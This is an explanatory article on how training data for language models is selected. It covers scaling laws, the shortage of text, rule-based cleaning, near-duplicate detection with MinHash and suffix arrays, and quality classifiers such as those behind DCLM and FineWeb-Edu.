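# Automated selection of training data for language models, and the scarcity of text as a limit on their improvement

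## What data is a language model trained on, and what does choosing it involve?

A large language model is a program that, given a passage, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot builds its answers by drawing one fragment after another from those probabilities. Models learn these probabilities from trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Nobody could read that much, so developers use automated data selection, which means writing programs that decide which documents to keep.

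An effective filter raises the average value of the text that remains, but it also reduces the amount. This reduction mattered little when the web seemed to hold far more text than computers could process. It matters more now. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the bottleneck is now data rather than computing power.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

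Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make roughly three English words, but the exact count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models. The smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others have 250,624, so the smallest model's tokenizer splits the same page into more tokens. Token counts from two developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

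A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually follows, the penalty at that position is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and about 10.8 when the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. The average penalty is called the loss. The training algorithm reduces the loss by making small adjustments to the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

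A model could lower its loss by memorising its training text, so researchers measure the loss on text held out of training. Some papers report this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Others use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

### Where the text comes from

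Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put the archive's size at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes in late 2023, with another 3 to 5 billion pages added each month. A lot of this is menus, error messages and boilerplate.

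DCLM-Pool, a research version of the Common Crawl archive, contains all the text Common Crawl gathered before 2023, a total of 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of DCLM-Pool, has about 3.8 trillion, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The pool is the full body of data from which training data is selected, and the retention rate is the share that survives the filter, here a little under 2%.

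After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks, since many questions on the web are followed only by more questions. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of a request and a good answer. Instruction tuning is part of supervised fine-tuning, a broader stage in which a model learns from demonstrations. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in an intermediate stage of more carefully chosen text, and 330 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Albalak and colleagues point out that when there are fewer candidate examples, developers can use more computation to judge each one.

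### The Chinchilla law

Most discussions of how much text a model needs start from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. People usually call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

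Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect model with unlimited text would still have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a sentence. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because β is so small, ten times as much text only cuts the data penalty roughly in half.

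Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a bigger model has to use less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

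Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter it needs 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion operations, or 6 × 10^23, and the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind had already used a similar amount of computation to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of text raised it by 0.09. Consistent with this, the finished Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

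Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, though. The team's estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and at 40 billion the same budget would be enough to train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. All their runs also stopped before completing one epoch (a full pass over the dataset). D in the formula therefore means unique tokens, and the value of repeated passes has to be estimated separately.

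The formula also has no variable for the kind of text, so a token of spam and a token of a textbook each add one to D. Data selection enters the formula only through the fitted constants, which can change with the dataset.

### Why deployed models train on much more

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A company that serves a model to the public also needs compute to run it, about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model saves compute on every token it processes in use.

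Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. The developer could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text to reach the same quality. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10^22 operations in use. Its longer training takes up part of that saving, leaving 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17% of the lifetime total.

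Training past the Chinchilla point only works if small models keep improving, so Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models. Their smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although more slowly than a law fitted at ordinary ratios would predict. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train past the Chinchilla point when a developer plans to draw many answers from the model for each question.

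Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Open-weight models* that training tokens per parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 for models with downloadable weights. By August 2025, recent models of this kind were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The table below adds 2026 models from *K2-Horizon* and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). The Llama figure comes from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and the figures for the three oldest models come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

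| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | about 690 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 22 trillion | about 3,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (about 670 per active parameter) |

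DeepSeek-V4-Pro has two ratios of training tokens to parameters because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Compute depends on these active parameters, which are the ones Epoch AI counts. Dividing by total parameters instead would make it seem that DeepSeek had followed the 2022 recipe almost exactly.

Heavy filtering can leave less text than developers now use to train a single model. The 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would be enough for a Chinchilla-style model of 190 billion parameters, but they are only about a sixth of what the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model trained on. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that language models generated them.

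### What "quality" means

Filters are usually meant to keep "high-quality" text, which Albalak and colleagues concede is "not a well-defined term". People tend to mean text that a human wrote and someone probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles. But which text is useful depends on the model's purpose. For example, one published rule for filtering computer code keeps files in which letters make up between 15 and 65% of the characters, and it would discard many books if applied to ordinary prose.

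The survey defines selection by its result. A selection method turns a pool of documents into a dataset, and it is good to the extent that a model trained on that dataset does well on an objective fixed in advance. The method has two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, such as the estimated probability that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that number to decide which documents to keep, for instance all those above 0.9.

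A high quality score doesn't guarantee that a document will improve the model. A document can look just like Wikipedia and add nothing the model has not already learned. The only direct test is to train one model on the selected text and another on different text, which is very expensive at full size. Researchers mostly use small, cheap proxy models instead and hope that the ranking of datasets carries over to large ones, though it may not. The K2 Team chose their mixture of sources by benchmark scores projected to full scale, instead of scores measured in small trial runs, and got a mixture heavy in web text. As of 2024, Albalak and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether quality filters are a good idea at all.

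### What it means for a subset to beat the full data

A claim that some filtered subset "beats" the full data can mean several things, and they do not have to agree.

Saying that a filtered subset is better than its full pool can mean that it produces a better model at equal compute, when the same model is trained on the same number of tokens. Suppose DCLM-Baseline is compared with its pool on a budget of 3.8 trillion tokens. The filtered run goes through its whole dataset once, while the other run draws 3.8 trillion tokens at random from the pool's 240 trillion. Neither run has to repeat data, so the filtered run isn't disadvantaged by losing the other 236 trillion tokens, and the result depends only on how much a model learns per token. Mohri and colleagues, who are sceptical of filtering, accept that the choice of data can make a large difference when compute is the constraint. The comparison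 changes when the budget exceeds 3.8 trillion tokens, because the filtered run then has to repeat data.

The claim that a subset beats the full pool can mean that it wins **after one pass over each** dataset. For the same model, a pass over the pool takes 63 times as much compute as a pass over DCLM-Baseline. A win for the subset is therefore impressive, since the model trained on less text and for less time. If the pool wins, longer training might explain the whole difference. Comparisons like this are common in instruction tuning, where the datasets are small enough to go through in full. They need a random baseline as a control, which is a randomly drawn subset of the same size. If the random subset does as well as the selected one, the selection method contributed nothing and a small dataset was enough.

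Or it can mean that the subset wins on **the best loss each dataset can reach with unlimited compute**. Mohri and colleagues define the value of a dataset this way, as the lowest loss over every possible model size and training length. In their experiments they approximate it by enlarging the model and repeating the text until the gains level off or the compute runs out. Here the discarded text counts in full. The Chinchilla constants give a feel for the stakes. For a model so large that its size penalty vanishes, the data penalty after one pass would be about 0.12 with 3.8 trillion tokens and 0.04 with 240 trillion, so the filtered text would have to make up about 0.08 through being better text. (Those constants come from other datasets, and repetition would shift both figures, so this is only an illustration.)

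A filter can therefore produce a better model at equal compute and still raise the lowest loss that training can reach. People who disagree about filtering often have different measures in mind. A university group with a few dozen processors will never exhaust its pool of text, so it should care about results at equal compute. The lowest reachable loss matters more to a company that can already train on all the good text it can find.

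## How is a raw web crawl cleaned with rules and deduplication?

Common Crawl stores a blog post with a lentil soup recipe, for example, as HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. That code also contains menus, a cookie notice, adverts and share buttons. A cleaning pipeline has to extract the recipe, check its language, test whether it looks like ordinary writing, and find out whether the dataset already contains the same text.

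### Extraction, language and rules

Common Crawl also offers a ready-made plain-text version of each page. Google researchers used that version to build C4, an early large web dataset described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Later teams mostly went back to the HTML, because the ready-made text still contains many menus and adverts. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) by training the same model on 28 billion tokens from each. The model did clearly better with text extracted from the HTML by trafilatura, an open-source program.

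Most extraction programs follow hand-written rules. jusText, for example, splits a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, its density of links and how many common words, such as "the", it contains. On a recipe page, it keeps a paragraph about simmering lentils and removes a row of links to other recipes.

The next step is to filter pages by language. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used a small classifier that recognises 176 languages from short runs of letters. They dropped every page whose best language scored below 0.65, which usually meant that the page had no natural text. The C4 team used a different classifier and required a 99% probability of English. After blocking unwanted sites, extracting the text and keeping only English, the RefinedWeb team had 48% of the original pages left.

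The pipeline then applies rules to the text itself. The table compares C4's rules with those in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher. Many later pipelines have reused the Gopher rules.

| What the rule checks | C4 | Gopher's web data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 5 sentences per page and 3 words per line | 50 to 100,000 words per page |
| Line endings | Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | At most 30% of lines end in an ellipsis |
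| Symbols | No curly brackets, a sign of computer code | At most 1 hash sign or ellipsis per 10 words |
| Words | No word from a list of obscenities, no "lorem ipsum" | Average length of 3 to 10 characters; 80% contain a letter; at least two of "the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with" |
| Lists | No rule | At most 90% of lines start with a bullet point |
| Repetition within a page | No rule | At most 30% of lines are duplicates; the commonest two-word phrase makes up at most 20% of characters |

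The soup recipe would probably survive both sets of rules, but C4's would remove ingredients such as "200 g red lentils" because those lines don't end in a full stop. The model would be trained only on the method, which has lines such as "Simmer for 20 minutes." Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, points out that the same rule deletes headings.

Gopher's common-word rule catches pages of search keywords, since "easy lentil soup best lentil soup recipe" contains none of the rule's eight words. For other languages, *FineWeb2* (2025) uses every word above a set frequency instead of a fixed number of words, because German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has only "the".

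The DeepMind team deliberately used simple rules because they worried that a classifier trained to recognise a source such as Wikipedia would throw out dialects. To test the rules, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples from each stage of the pipeline. The rules greatly reduced the loss on other collections of text, and removing duplicates reduced it further.

Most of these thresholds began as someone's judgement after looking at pages, but Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, tried to set theirs by experiment. C4's rule about line endings gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The team replaced it with a milder rule, which drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation and removes about 10% of the tokens. They started from over 50 statistics, tested 16 candidate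 rules in training runs and kept three, which together removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They measured that gain at equal compute on runs of 28 billion tokens, which were short enough that the models still had plenty of data after the rules removed a fifth of the pool.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

If a site copies a recipe from another site and changes one word, an exact comparison will miss the copy. Checking every pair of pages for similarity would take too much computation, since a billion pages make 5 × 10^17 pairs. Most pipelines use MinHash as a shortcut.

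The program first breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. Take three-word shingles and two short documents:

- A: soak the red lentils overnight then drain them well
- B: soak the red lentils overnight then rinse them well

Each has seven shingles. They share the first four, from "soak the red" to "lentils overnight then", and each has three of its own. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in both, which here is 4/10, or 0.4.

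The program then computes a signature for each document, which is a list of numbers, one from each of several hash functions. Each function turns every shingle in the document into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest. A and B get the same smallest number exactly when the lowest-numbered of all ten shingles is one of the four they share, which has a probability of 4/10. The fraction of hash functions on which two documents agree therefore estimates their similarity.

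In a small example, A and B share shingles 1 to 4, only A has 5 to 7, and only B has 8 to 10. Each hash function below takes a shingle's number x, does the arithmetic shown and keeps the remainder after division by 11.

| Hash function | Smallest value in A | Smallest value in B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 2x | 1 | 2 | No |
| 5x + 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 7x + 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

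Two of the four agree, so the estimate is 0.5, against a true value of 0.4. More hash functions would bring it closer.

Comparing the signatures of every pair would still take too long, so the program cuts each signature into bands and looks up which documents have an identical band. With two bands of two numbers each, A's first band is (0, 1) and B's is (2, 2), but the second band is (0, 0) for both, so the program flags A and B as duplicates. This is a mistake if the aim is to catch pages that are at least 75% alike.

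With b bands of r hashes each, two documents of similarity s match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b. This probability is 29% for the toy example. The FineWeb team used five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes, which lowers the probability for a pair like A and B to under 1%. The same settings identify 77% of pairs at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The program then groups matching pages into clusters and keeps one page at random from each.

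RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which gives a sharper cut-off. A pair with a similarity of 0.7, just under the target, has a 30% chance of a match instead of 56%, but the hashing takes about 80 times as much work.

### Copied passages and paraphrases

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a paragraph that two otherwise different pages share. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, find such passages with a suffix array. Their program joins the whole dataset into one long string and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single scan finds them all. The program then cuts repeats of 50 tokens or more.

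C4's makers had already removed repeated three-sentence spans, yet 7.18% of its tokens still belonged to repeated passages. A 61-word filler sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. MinHash flagged 3.04% of C4's documents, and 77% of these also contained a repeated passage found by the suffix array. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if many pages repeat a credit line, cutting repeated passages may delete the credit and leave the text it belongs to.

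Neither method would catch the soup recipe if it were reworded. For that, developers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SemDeDup, a common method, groups the embeddings into clusters and removes documents whose embeddings are too close to another's in the same cluster. *CuraWeb* (2026) ran a search of this kind after matching by words and found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, the worst of which was 99.96% redundant.

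A fixed similarity cut-off, typically 0.95, can also delete documents that are close in meaning but not redundant. CuraWeb's program instead uses a weighted vote to decide borderline cases, which kept a substantial number of technical documents from being deleted.

### What removing duplicates does for a model

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs each. The first was trained on the original C4, the second on C4 with near-duplicate documents removed using MinHash, and the third on C4 with repeated passages cut. They then generated text from each model without a prompt and checked it against the training text. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the first model were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word. The shares for the second and third models were 0.19% and 0.14%.

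Deduplication improved prediction less. Smaller models that the team trained the same way had about the same perplexity on deduplicated C4 text for all three versions. Cutting repeated passages from the training data lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points, compared with chance differences of about 1 point between the smaller runs.

Models still memorise some text after deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) covers the same models. The one trained after exact deduplication had memorised 1.2% of passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, compared with 3.6% for the one trained without deduplication. But passages with 408 copies or more remained much easier to extract, probably because no method fast enough for this much text catches every copy.

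Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, instead used benchmark scores to test many developers' belief that a good model needed books, papers and other hand-picked sources besides web pages. They trained identical models on web text alone and on The Pile, a popular curated collection, with the same number of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
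|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, before rules | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb, after rules | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, after rules and deduplication | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |

Clean web text beat the Pile, the curated collection, at both model sizes. But C4 did nearly as well as RefinedWeb, so the result is stronger evidence for web text in general than for the new pipeline. The Pile also needed cleaning, and when the team applied their own rules and deduplication to it, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with RefinedWeb.

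Deduplication was more dependable than the rules. It improved all four outside datasets the team tried it on, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, while the rules made one of the four worse.

### Deduplicating across crawls

Common Crawl releases its archive in snapshots, and the same page often appears in many of them. The FineWeb team had 96 snapshots, with about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They expected the best results from removing duplicates across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens was hardly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

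To find out why, Penedo and colleagues compared the 10% of text that had survived in a 2013 snapshot with the text they had removed from it, which they first deduplicated on its own. Training on the removed text produced a better model. The surviving text contained more adverts and lists of keywords. The team had worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so a page survived in the 2013 one only if no later snapshot contained a near copy. Good pages probably tend to stay online and be copied, so this procedure would have removed them from the old snapshots and left the junk.

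Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them matched RefinedWeb's scores. Further rules cut this to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. A classifier later picked a 1.3-trillion-token subset called FineWeb-Edu.

This result is weak evidence about longer training. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of 20 trillion, so it rarely contains many copies of the same page, as the team's simulation shows. Training on all 20 trillion could repeat a page dozens of times. The drop from 20 trillion to 4 trillion tokens suggests that about four-fifths of the text has a near copy in another snapshot. FineWeb therefore contains much less unique text than its advertised size implies.

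Developers have not settled on one policy since. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, deduplicated across snapshots. Removing exact duplicates across all of them eliminated 43% of the documents that remained after deduplication within each snapshot. MinHash then removed 24% of the rest, leaving 9.8 billion documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, keeps one copy of each page but records how many copies it had. Developers can use that count as a hint of quality and give widely copied pages more weight in training. The extra weight is capped because the largest clusters of copies tend to be spam.

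### More text from the same crawl

For years most teams treated text extraction as a fixed first step and chose a program for convenience. According to Freeburg, DCLM used resiliparse because it matched trafilatura in benchmark quality and ran eight times faster.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written rules with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that labels each block of a page as main content or not. Because the model only labels existing blocks, it cannot invent text. Running it on every page would take too much compute, so the team groups pages that share a template, runs the model on one page per group (0.4% of pages) and turns its labels into rules for the rest.

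On the team's own test of 7,887 pages, the extracted text scored 81.8% for overlap with human annotations, against 63.6% for trafilatura. The gain in model accuracy was much smaller, with the average on 13 benchmarks rising from 49.7% to 50.8% when models were trained on 62 billion tokens and the text was filtered the same way after extraction.

The choice of extractor also changes which pages pass the filters. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawl through resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then applied DCLM-Baseline's filters to each version. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. Combining the pages that passed, with slightly looser thresholds for two of the extractors, raised the yield by 71%, from 386 to 662 billion tokens. After another round of deduplication, the gain was still up to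 58%.

For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens, the average score on a broad set of tasks was about the same with the larger dataset (47.6) as with the smaller one (47.4). The MMLU score fell from 52.9 to 50.8, although the team lacked the computing power to check fully how much scores vary from run to run at this size. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's text alone to get a similar number of tokens gave worse results, with an average of 47.1 on the broad set of tasks and 47.4 on MMLU.

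Standard benchmarks can fail to show what content an extractor loses. When Li and colleagues made pages with tables a fifth of the training mix, models trained on text extracted by resiliparse scored 11.9% on questions about tables, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which generally deletes tables.

The team also trained 1-billion-parameter models on smaller and smaller samples of the data, so that the models had to be trained on the same text repeatedly. Combining extractors provided more unique tokens, and its advantage grew as the samples shrank.

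## How does a classifier score text quality, and how much does it help?

A page can pass every rule in a cleaning pipeline and still add very little to a model's training. For example, a rambling product review in correct English can pass because it has full stops, common words and no repeated lines. Developers therefore rank the remaining pages by a quality score, usually computed by a small model trained on a collection of text they trust, called a reference set.

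### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each web page. The model was a 5-gram model, which estimates the next token from counts of what followed the previous four tokens in its training text. Each page's score is its perplexity, which is lower when the page reads more like Wikipedia. If the model gives each token of a well-written article a probability of about 1/200, the article's perplexity is about 200. A list of search keywords might average 1/5,000 per token, for a perplexity of 5,000.

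The team built such models for 48 languages and split the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. They kept the tail because it held valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and forum posts full of specialist jargon. The lentil soup recipe would probably score badly too, since Wikipedia rarely gives cooking instructions.

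The team checked the ranking by computing word embeddings from each part and testing them on analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" English embeddings scored 77.9% when computed from the head, 74.2% from the middle and 62.0% from the tail. The gap was smaller in Polish, at 65.3% for the head and 59.9% for the tail.

### GPT-3's randomised cut-off

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 team trained a classifier to tell good text from ordinary text. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The ordinary examples were raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier uses the words on a page to compute a score s between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the page came from the good sources.

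The team selected pages with a random rule so that some pages unlike the reference set would be kept, whereas a fixed cut-off would have removed them all. For each page with score s, they drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if X was greater than 1 − s. In the version of the distribution they used, X exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^−α, so the page survives with probability (2 − s)^−α. The team set α to 9, which the table compares with a milder setting of 3.

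| Classifier score | Chance of survival, α = 9 | Chance of survival, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Filtering and deduplication together reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. The team says the filter lowered the loss on several other kinds of text, but gives no figures.

*The Pile* (2021) used the same method with α = 3, simply because that gave the amount of text needed. This setting kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, while α = 9 would have kept 6%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested the effect of strictness by training GPT-style models on datasets made with six values of α from 1 to 8, each 40 gigabytes in size. Strict filtering could make the models worse on a wide range of tasks. Evidently, resemblance to pages shared on Reddit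 was a poor guide to usefulness when the filter relied on it heavily.

### The DCLM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters under fixed conditions. Every team that enters its benchmark, DCLM, must use the same training code, so only the data can differ. The researchers built their own filter with fastText, an open-source program for training small, fast classifiers.

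Their reference set had 200,000 documents, each consisting of a request and a reply. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instruction examples. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its top-scoring answer and kept only pairs whose answer scored at least 5. The negative examples were 200,000 random web pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules.

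fastText gives every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a list of numbers. It averages these lists over a document and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs with the reference set. During training it adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the labels. Such a classifier can pick up an explanatory style, but it has no means of checking whether the explanation is correct.

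The team scored the pages left after rule-based filtering and deduplication and kept the top 10%. They compared this filter with others by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The scores below are for CORE, an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

| Filter applied after RefinedWeb's rules | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
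| PageRank (how heavily other sites link to the page's site), top 20% | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning (SemDeDup) | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| A language model's answer to whether the page suits training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a small model of trusted text | 29.0 |
| A small model's confidence in its best guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

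The best filter added 2.7 points, and the older perplexity method added 1.5. The team could not fully measure how much scores vary from run to run, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

The choice of reference set made a bigger difference. The next table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, all trained on 138 billion tokens with the same settings. OpenWebText2 is an open imitation of WebText.

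| Reference set | Documents kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

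On CORE, filtering with any of the three traditional reference sets did worse than using no classifier. This fits the 2021 finding about strict filtering, but with the new reference set the strictest threshold worked best. A developer therefore has to choose a retention rate for each classifier.

The MMLU column is harder to interpret because its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and most of these models scored barely higher. When the team repeated the comparison with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment during training larger, the unfiltered model stayed at 25.5% while the filtered one reached 38.3%. The filter's gain on MMLU therefore rose from 4 points to 13 because of a setting unrelated to the data. The gain on CORE varied much less, from 2.7 points at the lower rate to 4.4 at the higher one.

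Filtering also changed the value of hand-picked sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to C4 raised the smaller models' CORE score by 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2 points.

For their largest run, Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. They acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics.

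### Grades from a large model

Another approach is to have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train a small model to predict the grades. Developers do this because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 code samples for their value to a student learning to program. They then trained a classifier to predict the ratings from embeddings, and included the code it selected in the training data for a model called phi-1. In a test with 350 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at about 12% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model trained on the filtered code reached about 18% in fewer than half as many training steps.

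Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, applied the idea to web pages. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 460,000 pages and a rubric on which a page collects up to five points:

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts |
| Second | Material relevant to education, though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | A coherent introduction to ideas taught in school, possibly incomplete |
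| Fourth | A clear text like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material |
| Fifth | An outstanding text for teaching children, with thorough and easily followed reasoning |

The prompt required a short justification followed by a total score. The team specified primary and middle-school material to avoid favoring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

Next they trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the grades. The regression predicts a page's grade by multiplying each number in its embedding by a learned weight and adding up the results. The team kept every page with a rounded predicted grade of 3 or more. On 50,000 pages held out of training, the selections matched Llama's grades well, with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama graded 3 or more with the share of pages Llama graded 3 or more that were selected. Scoring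 all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. The selected pages, which contain about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, became FineWeb-Edu.

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu had about the same MMLU score as one trained on 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test.

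Yet the filtered data made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| C4 web pages | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

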